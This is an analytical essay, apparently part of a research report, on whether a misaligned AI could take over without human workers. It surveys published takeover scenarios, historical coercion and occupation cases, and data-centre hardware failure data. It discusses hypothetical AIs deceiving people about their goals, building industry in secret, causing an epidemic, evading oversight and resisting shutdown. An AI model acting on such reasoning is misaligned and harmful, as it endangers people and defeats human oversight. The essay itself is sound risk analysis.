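The small countries to which Karnofsky compares a secure headquarters import much of their fuel, medicine and machinery. If people found out what the headquarters was, they could refuse to sell it transformers and chips without having to get past its defences, much as Truman stopped supplying the French army in 1945. The AIs' factories would therefore have to be making nearly everything before people found out, or the AIs' allies would have to keep buying supplies unnoticed. A modest property might be enough to house the AIs, but factories for every part that wears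 out would need much more space.

### Machines that people hand over

An AI that already ran the factories would not have to build them in secret. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano said the single most likely route to catastrophe starts in a world where companies and governments have already deployed AI very widely. In that world, AI systems design and run warehouses, factories and data centres, design and operate robots, make most trades, and would fight any war. Companies and governments give AI these roles because it is useful, before anything goes wrong.

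People in this world also rely on AIs to detect and correct bad behaviour by other AIs, since few humans understand the most important industries well enough to do it. Christiano does not think this is bad in itself, and he expects good futures to go through this stage too. He worries that the AIs doing the work and the AIs checking it might turn against people together. He says this could happen if AIs trained to get high ratings found that disempowering people was an effective way to get them, or if AIs had behaved well in training only until they had an opportunity to do otherwise.

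An audience member asked whether people were already in this position, since many would die if the power grid failed. Christiano replied that he was talking about a particular class of AI systems, and that if every system trained with deep learning had turned on humanity at the time of the talk, people would probably have been fine. The danger in his scenario therefore depends on how much of the physical economy people have handed over, and to which systems. If one developer's AIs ran the robots and another's ran the power stations, the robots might lose electricity if they revolted alone.

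Software can also run a warehouse, deciding where every box goes, while people carry the boxes. Christiano includes AI-operated robots, but he does not say how many people still work alongside them. If there were many, the AIs would start the takeover with a workforce that already took their instructions, but they would have to keep those people working after the takeover was discovered. If there were few, the AIs might need people only to stay out of the way.

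*Takeover Not Required*, an essay by a MIRI writer, mainly argues that people will "willingly and enthusiastically" give AIs control of important infrastructure because doing so works, and will probably miss any chance to take it back. The AIs could then use that infrastructure for their own purposes, or to build their own power supply and supply chains.

Competition pushes people to hand decisions over to AIs. In one example, two investment firms use equally good trading AIs. One firm has a team study every recommendation before acting on it, and the other simply does what its AI suggests. If the AIs are better than human traders, the second firm makes far more money. The essay also cites Google, which in 2016 used an AI from its DeepMind laboratory to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40%. Once a saving like that becomes normal, giving it up looks like a loss. A hospital that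 used AI to save two hundred lives a week, up from one hundred, would find it very hard to switch the system off.

The essay argues that people would be unlikely to agree on a shutdown, even in an emergency. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the American government considered cutting all electric power for two minutes in his honour. Critics objected to the cost and the danger, and the country settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. A shutdown to stop a dangerous AI would last longer and need international agreement, and many people would not believe in the threat.

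This is a good argument that an AI could get people not to interfere without threatening anyone, but it explains less about who would do the repairs. The software that adjusted Google's cooling could not replace a broken pump, and the hospital in the example still has nurses and electricians. The essay explicitly sets aside how an AI with only a text connection to the internet would build an independent base, the stage at which it would stop needing human workers.

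Researchers at RAND, the American policy research organisation, have considered the same sort of handover. One paper on robotics warns that millions of robots could be one software update away from giving a hostile AI a body. In another scenario, an AI controls robots and drones as well as the control systems for water and power supplies. The control systems would let it open a valve or trip a breaker anywhere on the network, but it would need robots capable of the repair to mend a burst pipe.

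### Waiting until the robots are ready

*AI 2027*, published in 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a forecast written as a story with two endings. In the ending where American and Chinese developers keep racing each other, misaligned AIs become trusted advisers to both governments. The governments let them build up robot industries in special economic zones, partly by converting car factories. Officials agree because they are afraid of falling behind the other country, and companies agree because there is money in it. The AIs wait until the robots can maintain and expand their own economy, which happens by 2030. They then kill almost everyone because people have become an obstacle to further growth.

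The AIs in that ending don't have to threaten people into working for them or hide the robots' existence. They deceive people about their own goals. The story therefore answers AI Impacts' point that practice would attract attention, since people see the AIs learning to run factories and fund the work.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. In the book's story, an AI called Sable escapes its developer's control. It has no industry of its own, so it still needs people and does not kill everyone at once. It obtains money and gets people to work for it, some of them unknowingly. It then causes an epidemic that kills a great many people but does not end civilisation. The survivors, short of workers and desperate for treatments, give AIs more computing power and use robots to do the jobs of the dead.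 Humanity dies out only after Sable no longer needs people.

The epidemic does not fit neatly into compellence or payment. The survivors have received no demand, and they build robots because they need them. But Sable has made them worse off than Mohseni's no-interaction baseline, and that is why they do what it wants. An AI able to change people's circumstances without being noticed could get a lot of work out of them without threatening anyone. The risk would be large, since an epidemic could also kill the engineers the AI needed or bring down the grid, and Sable has no way to practise.

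### RAND's search for a route to extinction

For RAND's May 2025 study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Vermeer's team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that they asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They did not count a catastrophe that left survivors.

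RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examined nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the climate. The researchers found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, because people are too numerous and too dispersed. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, when a few thousand might be enough to revive the species, so an AI would also have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. The researchers could not rule out extinction by disease, or say whether it was likely. They found that extreme heating was an extinction threat, which potentially disproved their hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, but it was unclear what part AI would play.

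Two of the four requirements the team identified directly concern physical work. One is the ability to act in the world. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the study's conclusion that an AI would need either "the assistance of humans or the availability of generally capable robotics". The other is the ability to survive without human maintainers. In the disease scenario, the people who maintain the AI's hardware would be dying while it still had survivors to hunt down. RAND's researchers judged that once enough people were dead, the infrastructure AI currently relies on "would almost certainly shut down".

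The two requirements are hard to meet together. An AI that used human help to start the catastrophe would be destroying the source of that help. Robots would have to take over at about the moment the workers disappeared, before the buffer time described earlier ran out. Vermeer thinks developers could plausibly create an AI that met all four requirements, perhaps without meaning to.

### Control without killing everyone

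An organisation that works on existential risk published a critical reply to the study. Its main objection is that conquerors rarely take control by killing everybody. They show enough strength, and do enough damage to the other side's ability to resist, that the rest give up. Its example is the Netherlands in 1940, which surrendered after German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, because further resistance seemed pointless. The critics put this at roughly one death for every 10,000 inhabitants, in a country of some 9 million. They argue that once an AI had control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time it liked.

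The example shows that a small number of deaths can end organised resistance in a whole country. Even counting the Dutch soldiers who died in the preceding days of fighting, well under one in a thousand of the population was killed. RAND's calculations of how many people would survive a weapon are therefore little help in judging how easily an AI could take control.

The ratio understates how much force was necessary. German troops were already deep inside the country, their air force could have repeated the attack, and the Germans threatened to bomb Utrecht next. The bombing of Rotterdam showed the Dutch command what would follow if it fought on. An AI that killed 1,150 people without an army behind it, or without any way to do it again, would have committed an atrocity and alerted everyone, but it would not have had the same power to force a surrender.

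The surrender also required someone with the authority to order it. General Winkelman, the Dutch commander, could order his soldiers to stop fighting, and most did, though troops in Zeeland held out a little longer. He could not surrender for Britain or for the Dutch government, which had left for London and continued the war from there. A misaligned AI would need everyone able to shut it down to leave it alone, and no general or president could order the whole world to do that. It might have to repeat something like the bombing of Rotterdam with each government that held out, while the others learned about the threat.

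The surrender gave the Germans a country whose people were still alive and could still run its trains and power stations. Occupiers have often exploited such labor. If an AI took control in a similar way, it would have human workers from the first day and would not need robots yet. The critics are right that an AI in firm control could wait before causing human extinction, but only if its hardware kept working in the meantime, and at first that would require people to maintain it.

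The critics suggest that an AI could break into banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people for whatever it needed. It could also manipulate the news and social media so that people did not resist. One of them added, in reply to a reader, that a power in control of a population could order part of it to act against the rest, as has happened in genocides. This is compellence on a very large scale, and it is the only one of these scenarios in which forcing people to act is a main part of the plan.

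Another objection is that RAND looked at only three methods and a superintelligent AI might find others. This is a fair criticism of RAND's conclusion that extinction would be very hard to bring about. It is weaker against the requirement that the AI survive without human maintainers, because that requirement applies whatever method the AI uses.

RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* looks beyond extinction to loss of control in the broad sense, a failure of human oversight that could happen with every power station fully staffed. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control, though Axios also notes recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own. According to Axios, systems capable of causing loss of control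 would have to be much better at planning on their own over long periods, hiding what they do, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut them down. Nothing on this list requires an AI to repair its own hardware, and nearly all of it concerns avoiding interference.

### Comparing the scenarios

A written scenario can show that a sequence of events is consistent, and it can reveal a step that nobody has explained. In principle it can also refute a claim that something is impossible, which is why RAND's team looked for one. But it cannot show that the sequence is likely. Adding detail makes a story easier to picture but less probable, because each detail is one more thing that has to happen. Authors can also give a character whatever the plot requires, so a robot factory that opens on schedule in a story is not evidence that real ones will.

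Agreement between the scenarios is weak evidence because the writers read one another's work. Karnofsky's appendix refers readers to Christiano for a fuller version of one scenario, and Yudkowsky co-founded the institute that published *Takeover Not Required*. Still, writers who think takeover is a serious danger seldom have the AI kill its maintenance workers before it has something to replace them. They disagree much more about how it gets the replacements.

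| Scenario | Who does the physical work | Does the AI force people to act? | When the AI stops needing people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AGI Ruin* | One unwitting helper, then microscopic machines that copy themselves | No | Almost at once |
| AI Impacts' reply to it | Power workers, chip engineers and many others | Possibly, if it enslaves experts | Only after it has tested every skill it needs |
| Cold Takes | Paid, deceived or blackmailed allies, then AI-run factories | Yes, but only a few people | When its headquarters can make enough machines; no date |
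| Christiano | Factories and robots that AIs already run, perhaps with human staff | No | Possibly before the takeover begins |
| MIRI | The existing economy, then supply chains of the AI's own | No | Unspecified |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Converted car factories, then robots | No | By 2030 |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Paid or unwitting helpers, then robots that replace the dead | Indirectly, by causing an epidemic | After the epidemic, once it has its own industry |
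| RAND's extinction study | Persuaded or deceived people, or general-purpose robots | Not necessarily | Before society collapses |
| The critics' reply to RAND | People whom the AI hires, manipulates or orders to act | Yes, in one version | No deadline, as long as people keep working |

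## What wars, occupations and coups show about taking and compelling

No AI has tried to hold a data centre against its owners, but governments, armies and plotters have often tried to take things or to make other people work for them. We can use their record to test two claims the argument has relied on so far: that it is easier to make people stay away than to make them act, and that someone who holds a thing by force may still be unable to run it.

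### Counting threats between states

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) collects 210 episodes in which one state demanded that another change something and threatened military force if it refused. The demand had to concern something already in place, such as troops that had crossed a border. The dataset leaves out the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai's 1950 warning to the United States not to enter North Korea, because American troops had not yet done so. It also leaves out threats between countries already at war, and threats to or from rebels and terrorists.

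The target met the demands in full in 87 of the 210 episodes, or 41.4%. A challenger whose threat failed could still get its way by force. Iraq refused to leave Kuwait in 1990, for example, and an American-led coalition then drove its army out. Sechser records this as a failed threat followed by successful force, so his success rate leaves out challengers who won by force after their threats failed.

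Few of the demands resemble what an AI would want from a chip factory. About 59% of the episodes involved territory and 47% a change of policy, with some involving both. Only 15 episodes involved reparations, which come closest because the victim may have to keep delivering. The disputes over German reparations after the First World War count as several episodes because Britain and France made a new threat of force each time they made new demands. An AI that had to threaten its suppliers for ten years might also have to make a new threat with each new demand.

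Sechser found that compellent threats rarely include an explicit deadline, because leaders like to keep their options open in a crisis. This counts against Schelling's claim that such threats must have one.

### Whether compelling is harder than deterring

Sechser collects four reasons that scholars have given for thinking that compelling is harder than deterring. Schelling argued that the challenger has to make the first move towards war, which makes its threat harder to believe. Barry Posen argued that giving in to a compellent threat invites further demands, whereas heeding a deterrent one does not. Robert Art pointed to humiliation, because a government that heeds a warning can claim that it never meant to act, but one that hands over a province has plainly lost. Finally, psychologists have found that people are more reluctant to lose something than they are eager to gain it.

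Some of these reasons apply to an AI more strongly than others do. A technician threatened in private suffers little humiliation, because she may never have to tell anyone that she gave in. But she has good reason to fear further demands, since an AI that needs ten years of maintenance is certain to make them.

In the available figures, deterrent threats succeed more often than compellent ones, as expected. Sechser cites two studies of extended deterrence, which means threats meant to protect another country. Paul Huth found that they worked about 59% of the time, and Vesna Danilovic, looking only at great powers, found 50%. Both rates are higher than the 41.4% for compellent threats, but Sechser calls the comparison tentative because different circumstances prompt the two kinds of threat. A state tries to deter when it thinks an attack is coming and to compel when it wants something, and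 in either case it can choose not to make a threat it expects to fail.

It is also hard to tell when deterrence has worked. If a state threatens its neighbour and the neighbour doesn't attack, the neighbour may never have intended to. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein made this criticism of Huth's earlier work with Bruce Russett, and it implies that the deterrence figures are too high. But many successful deterrent threats never get into a dataset, because nobody has to state them and no crisis occurs, which suggests that the figures are too low. I doubt anyone can say which error is larger.

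Even taken at face value, a gap of 9 to 18 percentage points between the success rates of deterrence and compellence is modest, and a deterrent threat that fails four times in ten would protect an AI poorly if it needed everyone to stay away. If an AI had to deter five governments that were each seriously considering an attack, with an independent 59% chance of success each time, all five would hold back only about 7% of the time. Two compellent demands, each with an independent 41% chance of success, would both succeed about 17% of the time.

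### Taking first and warning afterwards

Sechser also excludes cases in which the challenger already had what it wanted. If a state occupies an island and then demands that the previous owner renounce its claim, the target "need do nothing at all" to comply, so he treats the demand as deterrence. In 1996 Greece and Turkey took turns planting flags on an islet called Imia in Greek and Kardak in Turkish, and each warned the other to drop its claim, but none of those warnings counts as a compellent threat.

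By this rule, an AI that locked the owners out of a data centre and then told them to stay away would be deterring them. The owners would probably think it was compelling them to give up the building. Lebow and Stein argued that one side can see a threat as deterrence while the other sees it as compellence. When the United States threatened China in the 1950s to protect Taiwan, Americans thought they were defending an existing arrangement, while Beijing thought the United States was forcing it to accept the division of its country. Sechser classifies such threats by who physically held what when the threat was made. That makes the coding consistent, but it would not weaken the owners' determination to get their building back.

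States have nevertheless gained land much more often by seizing it than by threatening other states. The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018) quotes the political scientist Daniel Altman, who counted 112 seizures of territory between 1918 and 2016, against 13 publicly declared threats that made another state hand territory over. The article calls these numbers slightly misleading. They count only successful gains, so they do not show how often each method failed. Seizure is also risky. According to the Dickey Center at Dartmouth College, Altman's later book covers 175 attempts at conquest up to 2024 and shows that miscalculated seizures started many of the wars since 1945.

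The kind of land matters too. Altman found that recent seizures have mostly involved small areas, often with no inhabitants and no garrison. An empty island is ideal to seize because it needs no upkeep, whereas a data centre that nobody maintained would stop being useful well within ten years.

In 1962 the Soviet Union hoped to finish its missile sites in Cuba before the Americans discovered them, so that the United States would face an accomplished fact. The Americans found the sites before they were finished and threatened war unless the Soviets removed the missiles. An AI building its own industry in secret would be taking a similar gamble, but it would have to hide more, for longer.

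### Weapons that can destroy but not hold

In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) argue that nuclear weapons, despite their enormous destructive power, don't help a state get what it demands. In their theory, threats meant to compel are more likely to work if the challenger could credibly seize the thing in dispute, and if carrying out the threat would do the challenger little harm. Nuclear weapons meet neither condition. A bomb can flatten a disputed city but cannot occupy it or rescue hostages from it, and a state that used one in a border dispute would turn much of the world against itself.

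*Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book, tests this against Sechser's 210 episodes. It counts a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger used no force. Challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 32% for those without. The rate was 16% when only the challenger had nuclear weapons. After controlling for the balance of conventional forces, the stakes and other factors, the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from chance. This suggests that nuclear states are no better at getting what they demand through threats, but it doesn't show that they are worse.

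In the chapter's data, nuclear states tended to make easier demands than other states, so harder demands don't explain why they failed more often. Of their demands, 51% concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72% for other states. Some of their failed demands were for small concessions. North Korea did not release the crew of the American ship *Pueblo* in response to American threats in 1968, and Iran did not release the embassy hostages in 1979.

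These results support the part of the theory about seizure only indirectly, because Sechser and Fuhrmann compared states with and without nuclear weapons and did not measure whether each challenger could have seized what it demanded. Sechser's 2011 figures fit poorly with a simple version of the theory. Challengers that outspent their targets on their armed forces got full compliance in 36% of episodes, while those that spent less got it in 60%. Weak states may threaten only when they expect to win, and Sechser has argued elsewhere that giving in to a powerful state does more damage to the target's reputation. A strong state may also skip the threat and take what it wants. It remains plausible that an AI able to seize something could more easily get it by demanding it, but the data have not established this.

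Downes and Glaser, in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, object that having nuclear weapons is different from threatening to use them. They find a nuclear threat in only six of the 50 pairings in Sechser's data in which the challenger had nuclear weapons. Their own search turned up ten nuclear compellent threats since 1945, two of which barely qualify. Three of the ten succeeded: the American threat to keep bombing Japan in 1945, the American threat over Cuba in 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats that pushed China back into border talks in 1969. With so few cases, this 30% success rate is very weak evidence of how nuclear threats compare with ordinary ones. Even if the ten were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

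Downes and Glaser's explanation of the successes is more useful than the percentage. They argue that in most crises each side knows roughly what the other can do, and the side that is weaker or cares less backs out early. The states left in the crisis are well matched, so their weapons do not predict who will win. When a nuclear threat comes as a shock, the target has had no chance to back out, so a large nuclear advantage should help the challenger. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, the version they published in 2026, keeps this distinction.

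An AI takeover would probably begin as a surprise, since a company that rents out servers does not think it is entering a confrontation. But surprise alone doesn't make a threat work. The Soviet Union threatened Britain and France with rockets during the Suez crisis of 1956. Downes and Glaser class the threat as a surprise, but also as a failure, because the two countries very likely withdrew for other reasons.

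An AI with an engineered disease and no robots would resemble a nuclear state without an army, able to destroy a city but not to run it. In one respect, though, its threat might be more believable than a nuclear state's. Sechser and Fuhrmann's argument depends on the challenger having little at stake compared with what it would lose by using the weapon. They accept that nuclear weapons could provide leverage if the stakes were very high and the challenger had no adequate conventional forces, but they think this is very rare. An AI would be in that position if it expected people to switch it off and had no other way to stop them.

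### Berlin, March 1920

On 13 March 1920 a brigade of about 5,000 men marched into Berlin to overthrow Germany's elected government and install Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, as chancellor. The plotters got people to stay out of their way. Most of the army's commanders refused to fire on fellow soldiers, and the ministers fled. By early that morning Kapp's men held the government quarter.

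Kapp and his troops could not get the state to govern for them. The fleeing ministers and the trade unions called a general strike, which stopped the trains and the newspapers and cut off much of Berlin's gas and electricity. Senior civil servants refused to carry out orders. The central bank would not pay out money without a valid signature, and the brigade's commander reportedly declined to break into the vault. Kapp gave up on 17 March.

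The effect of the strike is hard to separate from that of the officials' resistance, since both began within days of each other and Kapp's support in the army was also weakening. The difference would matter for an AI, because software could probably replace the officials sooner than robots could replace the power station workers.

Kapp's aim also made him unusually dependent on other people, because he wanted to govern Germany, and governing consists largely of getting others to carry out orders. An AI that only wanted to keep one data centre running could do without working ministries.

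### The Ruhr, 1923

In January 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel district, because Germany had fallen behind on reparations deliveries. France sent engineers to supervise the mines and soldiers to protect the engineers. The German government told officials, miners and railway workers not to cooperate, and paid those who stopped work.

The occupiers loaded coal and coke from the heaps beside the mines, but they needed miners to dig more, and the Ruhr produced less than half as much coal in 1923 as in 1922. They also needed railwaymen to move the coal. When the German railwaymen walked out, the French and Belgians brought in about ten thousand of their own to run the lines. They expelled more than 100,000 people, mostly officials, railwaymen and their families. At the Krupp works in Essen, French soldiers who had come to requisition vehicles fired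 on a crowd of workers and killed thirteen.

Passive resistance lasted until September, when a new chancellor, Gustav Stresemann, called it off. The government had been printing money to pay for it, and the currency had become almost worthless. In November the mine owners agreed to deliver coal to the occupiers. The historian Sally Marks estimated that the occupation made a net profit of nearly 900 million gold marks.

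The German workers had much of what they needed to use their leverage. They knew whom they were refusing, they had unions to organise them, and the national government paid their wages. But the money ran out while the French were still willing to continue. The occupiers could draw on the heaps of coal, and the imported railwaymen made them less dependent on local workers.

France could draw on millions of French workers who had nothing to do with the strike. A misaligned AI would have no home population to draw on. It could hire people from elsewhere who didn't know or care what they were working for, or it could send robots. Without either, a refusal to work like the one in the Ruhr might stop it within weeks.

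### How much an occupier can extract

In *Does Conquest Pay?*, Liberman (1996) tests the view that modern industry depends too much on willing cooperation for conquest to be profitable. His cases include the occupation of the Ruhr, the German occupations of both world wars, the Japanese empire and Soviet relations with Eastern Europe. He concludes that ruthless invaders can exploit industrial societies by repressing opposition and compelling the defeated to collaborate.

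Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor* compares France's payments to Germany after 1940 with German reparations after the First World War. From 1923 to 1931 Germany paid the Allies the equivalent of 83% of one year's GDP, a burden that helped Hitler justify the next war. The Vichy government, which ran France in collaboration with the Germans, paid much more, and much faster. Germany initially charged it 400 million francs a day for the occupying army. Estimates of the share of French output that went to Germany in 1943, the peak year, range from about a third to just over half.

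The economists whose work the magazine describes think that this was probably the "maximum degree of exploitation that is feasible when a state is left intact". Leaving the state intact made the scale possible. French tax offices raised the money, French police kept order, French managers ran factories that now supplied the occupier, and most workers kept doing the jobs they already had.

Germany had more trouble when it demanded that people do something new. In 1942 it wanted French workers for factories in Germany, and Vichy offered to send them in exchange for French prisoners of war. When too few volunteered, Vichy conscripted young men from February 1943. More than 600,000 workers went to Germany, but many others hid, and some joined the resistance. In September 1943 Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, agreed with the French minister of production to exempt factories in France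 that were working for Germany. He thought he would get more out of the workers by leaving them there.

This is the best historical evidence that an AI could keep a modern economy running by force. But people complied under threat from an army that had just defeated France, and those who obeyed could usually expect to keep their homes, wages and ration cards. An AI would have to give the same assurance to people who might suspect that it planned to replace them.

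The extraction lasted only four years, and some of it came from workers eating less and factories putting off replacing worn-out machines. An occupier who expects to win the war soon can accept that, but an AI that needed chips for decades could not, because it would be using up the industry it depended on.

### Small forces and local allies

In a 2020 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, used three Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the sixteenth century as precedents for AI takeover. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque took Goa and Malacca, two of the most important ports in Asia, with a few ships and one or two thousand soldiers. Kokotajlo argued that a modest advantage in technology and strategy had been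 enough for small groups to subdue far larger ones, so an AI might not need an overwhelming lead either. He acknowledged that he was not a historian and that three cases prove nothing about AI.

The invaders were few, but they had many local allies. Cortés needed a great many people to act for him, and he got them by offering something they wanted. Tens of thousands of indigenous soldiers, most famously from Tlaxcala, fought beside him to be rid of the Aztecs. Smallpox also weakened the Aztecs, killing a large part of their capital's population before the final siege. Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war and found allies among peoples whom the Incas had conquered. Albuquerque attacked Goa with the help of Timoji, a local privateer.

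In these cases, a small group got a large one to fight for it. This strengthens Kokotajlo's argument in one way, since an AI that can write persuasively in every language should find it easier than Cortés did to discover who resents whom. But it also makes the cases worse evidence that an AI could succeed if people only stayed out of its way.

These expeditions were also selected for their success. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés in 1520, led his own expedition to Florida in 1528 with similar weapons. About 300 men marched inland, and four of them eventually reached Mexico. Any estimate of an AI's odds based on such expeditions would have to include his.

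Atahualpa had a room filled with gold for his ransom, and the Spaniards killed him anyway, which is what victims of compellent threats fear. The Spaniards could carry off gold once, but for food, building and mining they needed workers, whom they got largely through local lords and existing systems of tribute and labour service. Epidemics then killed most of these workers, and in many places the colonists replaced them with enslaved Africans. An AI that released a disease before its robots were ready could not replace its workers this way, because there would be no other continent to bring them from.

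Albuquerque's approach was closer to living off an economy without running it. He wanted the Portuguese to control and tax trade from a few fortified ports, while Asian merchants went on sailing much as before. The empire that followed could do this with few people because the merchants had their own reasons to keep trading.

### Where an AI differs from a human conqueror

Most of these conquerors needed the same things as the people they conquered. Soldiers eat, fall ill and want to go home, so defenders could starve them, ambush them or wait for them to tire. Kapp's commander had scruples about robbing a bank. None of these weaknesses would apply to software with backups in several countries. People resisting an AI would have to exploit other weaknesses, such as its need for electricity, cooling and network connections, which they have much less practice doing.

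The conquerors also benefited from sharing human needs. A Belgian railwayman could drive a German train, and a Spanish soldier could dig a ditch, cook or mend a wall if nobody else would. Every army brings its own general-purpose labour, even when it plans to make others do the work. An AI without robots would bring none, so from the first day it would depend on local workers more than any occupier in these cases did.

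What a conqueror wants to consume also matters. Germany took food from France, and hungry workers are less productive. An AI would compete with its workers for electricity and for the labour needed to make chips, but not for food. If it chose to, it might be able to take a large share of an economy's output and still leave people better fed than the French were in 1943.

The biggest difference between these cases and a misaligned AI is that the AI could act in secret. An army cannot occupy a country without its inhabitants noticing, as they did in the Ruhr and when Cortés reached Tlaxcala. If an AI worked through companies whose staff did not know about it, people would not know there was anything to resist, and the history of coercion would start to apply only when they found out.

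## How much human work AI systems depend on today

An AI that took control of a data centre in 2026 would depend on the same work as its current owners do. People do some of that work on site and the rest in power stations, chip factories, the firms that equip those factories, and mines on several continents. If all these people stopped working, some of the machinery would stop within days, but it might be years before the AI was affected by the lack of new chips.

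### The people in the building

Estimates of how many people work at a large AI data centre vary widely. *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs* (Pitcock, 2026), written for Oracle, which runs such sites, claims that each typically has more than a thousand workers as operations begin and grow. At one of Oracle's sites, in Abilene, Texas, the main developer has promised to employ 57 people permanently (Quartz, 2026). That figure is a minimum in a tax agreement, and another developer there plans to hire over 100. Meta expects about 500 permanent workers in Louisiana, and Microsoft up to 600 in Indiana. A large campus therefore probably has hundreds of staff.

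Data-centre staff repair the electrical and cooling systems, swap servers, guard the building and order parts. The Uptime Institute advises data-centre operators, and its *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that 53% of operators struggled to fill vacancies with qualified people, up from 46% a year earlier. Electrical work was one of the two areas where operators most often lacked skills. This shortage gives workers more leverage.

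### What breaks, and how often

While Meta was training its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Newer hardware fails often too. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs. That is about 22 a year for every 100 GPUs, compared with 17 at Meta, although the two companies counted different things.

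Software can deal with most of these failures. Meta reported that people had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a year of running 128 second-hand Nvidia V100s, a GPU model launched in 2017. Of 58 incidents, 50 needed only a restart or a reboot. The other eight required replacing five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU.

Published GPU failure rates disagree partly because they mix GPUs that interrupt a job with GPUs that die. An AFP article on SpaceDaily gives an annual failure rate of 9%, from Meta's Llama study. Meta blamed 148 interruptions on faulty GPUs and 72 on their memory, and scaling that total up to a year gives the same 9%. But a GPU that interrupts a job may work again after a reset, so the share that die each year is probably lower. In *DumpsterCluster* it was under 1%, though only one GPU died, which is too few to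 establish a rate, and the operators had picked out the good chips beforehand.

Other clusters have failed more often. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. New clusters also have early faults. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of thousands of GPUs where engineers cut the daily hardware failure rate from 2% to 0.1% by tracking down recurring errors. An AI would be better off seizing a cluster whose early faults had already been fixed.

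An AI might try to predict hardware failures. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings*, trained a system on sensor readings and repair tickets from a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs. For the failures it caught, the typical warning came 17 to 36 hours ahead, depending on the type of fault. It caught 80% of overheating cases but only a third of uncorrectable memory errors. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Predict, Prioritize*, studied another cluster and concluded that the timing of major GPU failures is too random to predict. They ranked machines by risk instead, and 64% of later failures occurred in the riskiest 5%. Either method lets software move work off a doubtful GPU, but somebody still has to replace the GPU.

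### How long the chips would last

In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke disputes the claim, common among critics of the AI industry, that GPUs last three years at most under heavy use. He traces it to an anonymous Google engineer, whom an anonymous investor quoted on social media. As counterevidence, he points to Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. In the best-cooled part of the machine, more than 95% of GPUs were still working after three years. After six years, survival ranged from over 90% to just over 60%, depending on how close a GPU was to the cold air. Titan's chips drew less power than today's, so this is only indirect evidence.

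More recent practice supports this. GPUs at the French supercomputer Jean Zay do intensive work for five to six years and then lighter work for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). Amazon's cloud division said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, though this is the company's own account of its equipment.

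Much of the argument about chip lifespan is about money. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) notes that a chip may be competitive at the frontier for only one or two years and still be worth running for five or six. Operators in the Uptime survey replace servers after about 41 months, largely because better ones have arrived. A misaligned AI would not have to replace servers that early unless it was competing with AIs that had newer chips.

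If nobody replaced failed hardware, 62% of GPUs would still work after five years at the pessimistic failure rate of 9% a year, and 90% would at 2% a year. This assumes that software can isolate a failed GPU and keep using its neighbours. AI servers usually hold eight GPUs. If one failure disabled the whole server, only 2% of servers would survive five years at the higher rate, and 45% at the lower one. The AI's ability to work around faults could therefore matter more than the quality of its chips. Wear as the GPUs age would lower all these figures.

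### Running with nobody inside

In the best-known trial of an unattended data centre, Microsoft sealed 864 servers in a steel tube filled with nitrogen and sank it off Orkney, in Scotland, in 2018. When the company raised the tube two years later, it reported that the servers had failed at one-eighth the rate of a matching group on land. It thought the nitrogen and the absence of people bumping into things might explain the difference. But these were ordinary cloud servers, which run much cooler than GPUs, and the tube got its electricity by cable from a grid that people maintained.

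Since then, companies have automated the software side of repairs. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that reliability improved steadily after engineers added automatic fault detection and recovery to a cluster of up to 2,144 AI chips. Lablup, whose own software managed the B200 cluster, found that automatic restarts rescued 4 of 12 failed training runs, while manual restarts rescued one in eight. Futuriom's *Clockwork.io Guarantees AI Training Uptime* (2026) reports that another vendor, Clockwork.io, guarantees its software will resolve 90% of training failures.

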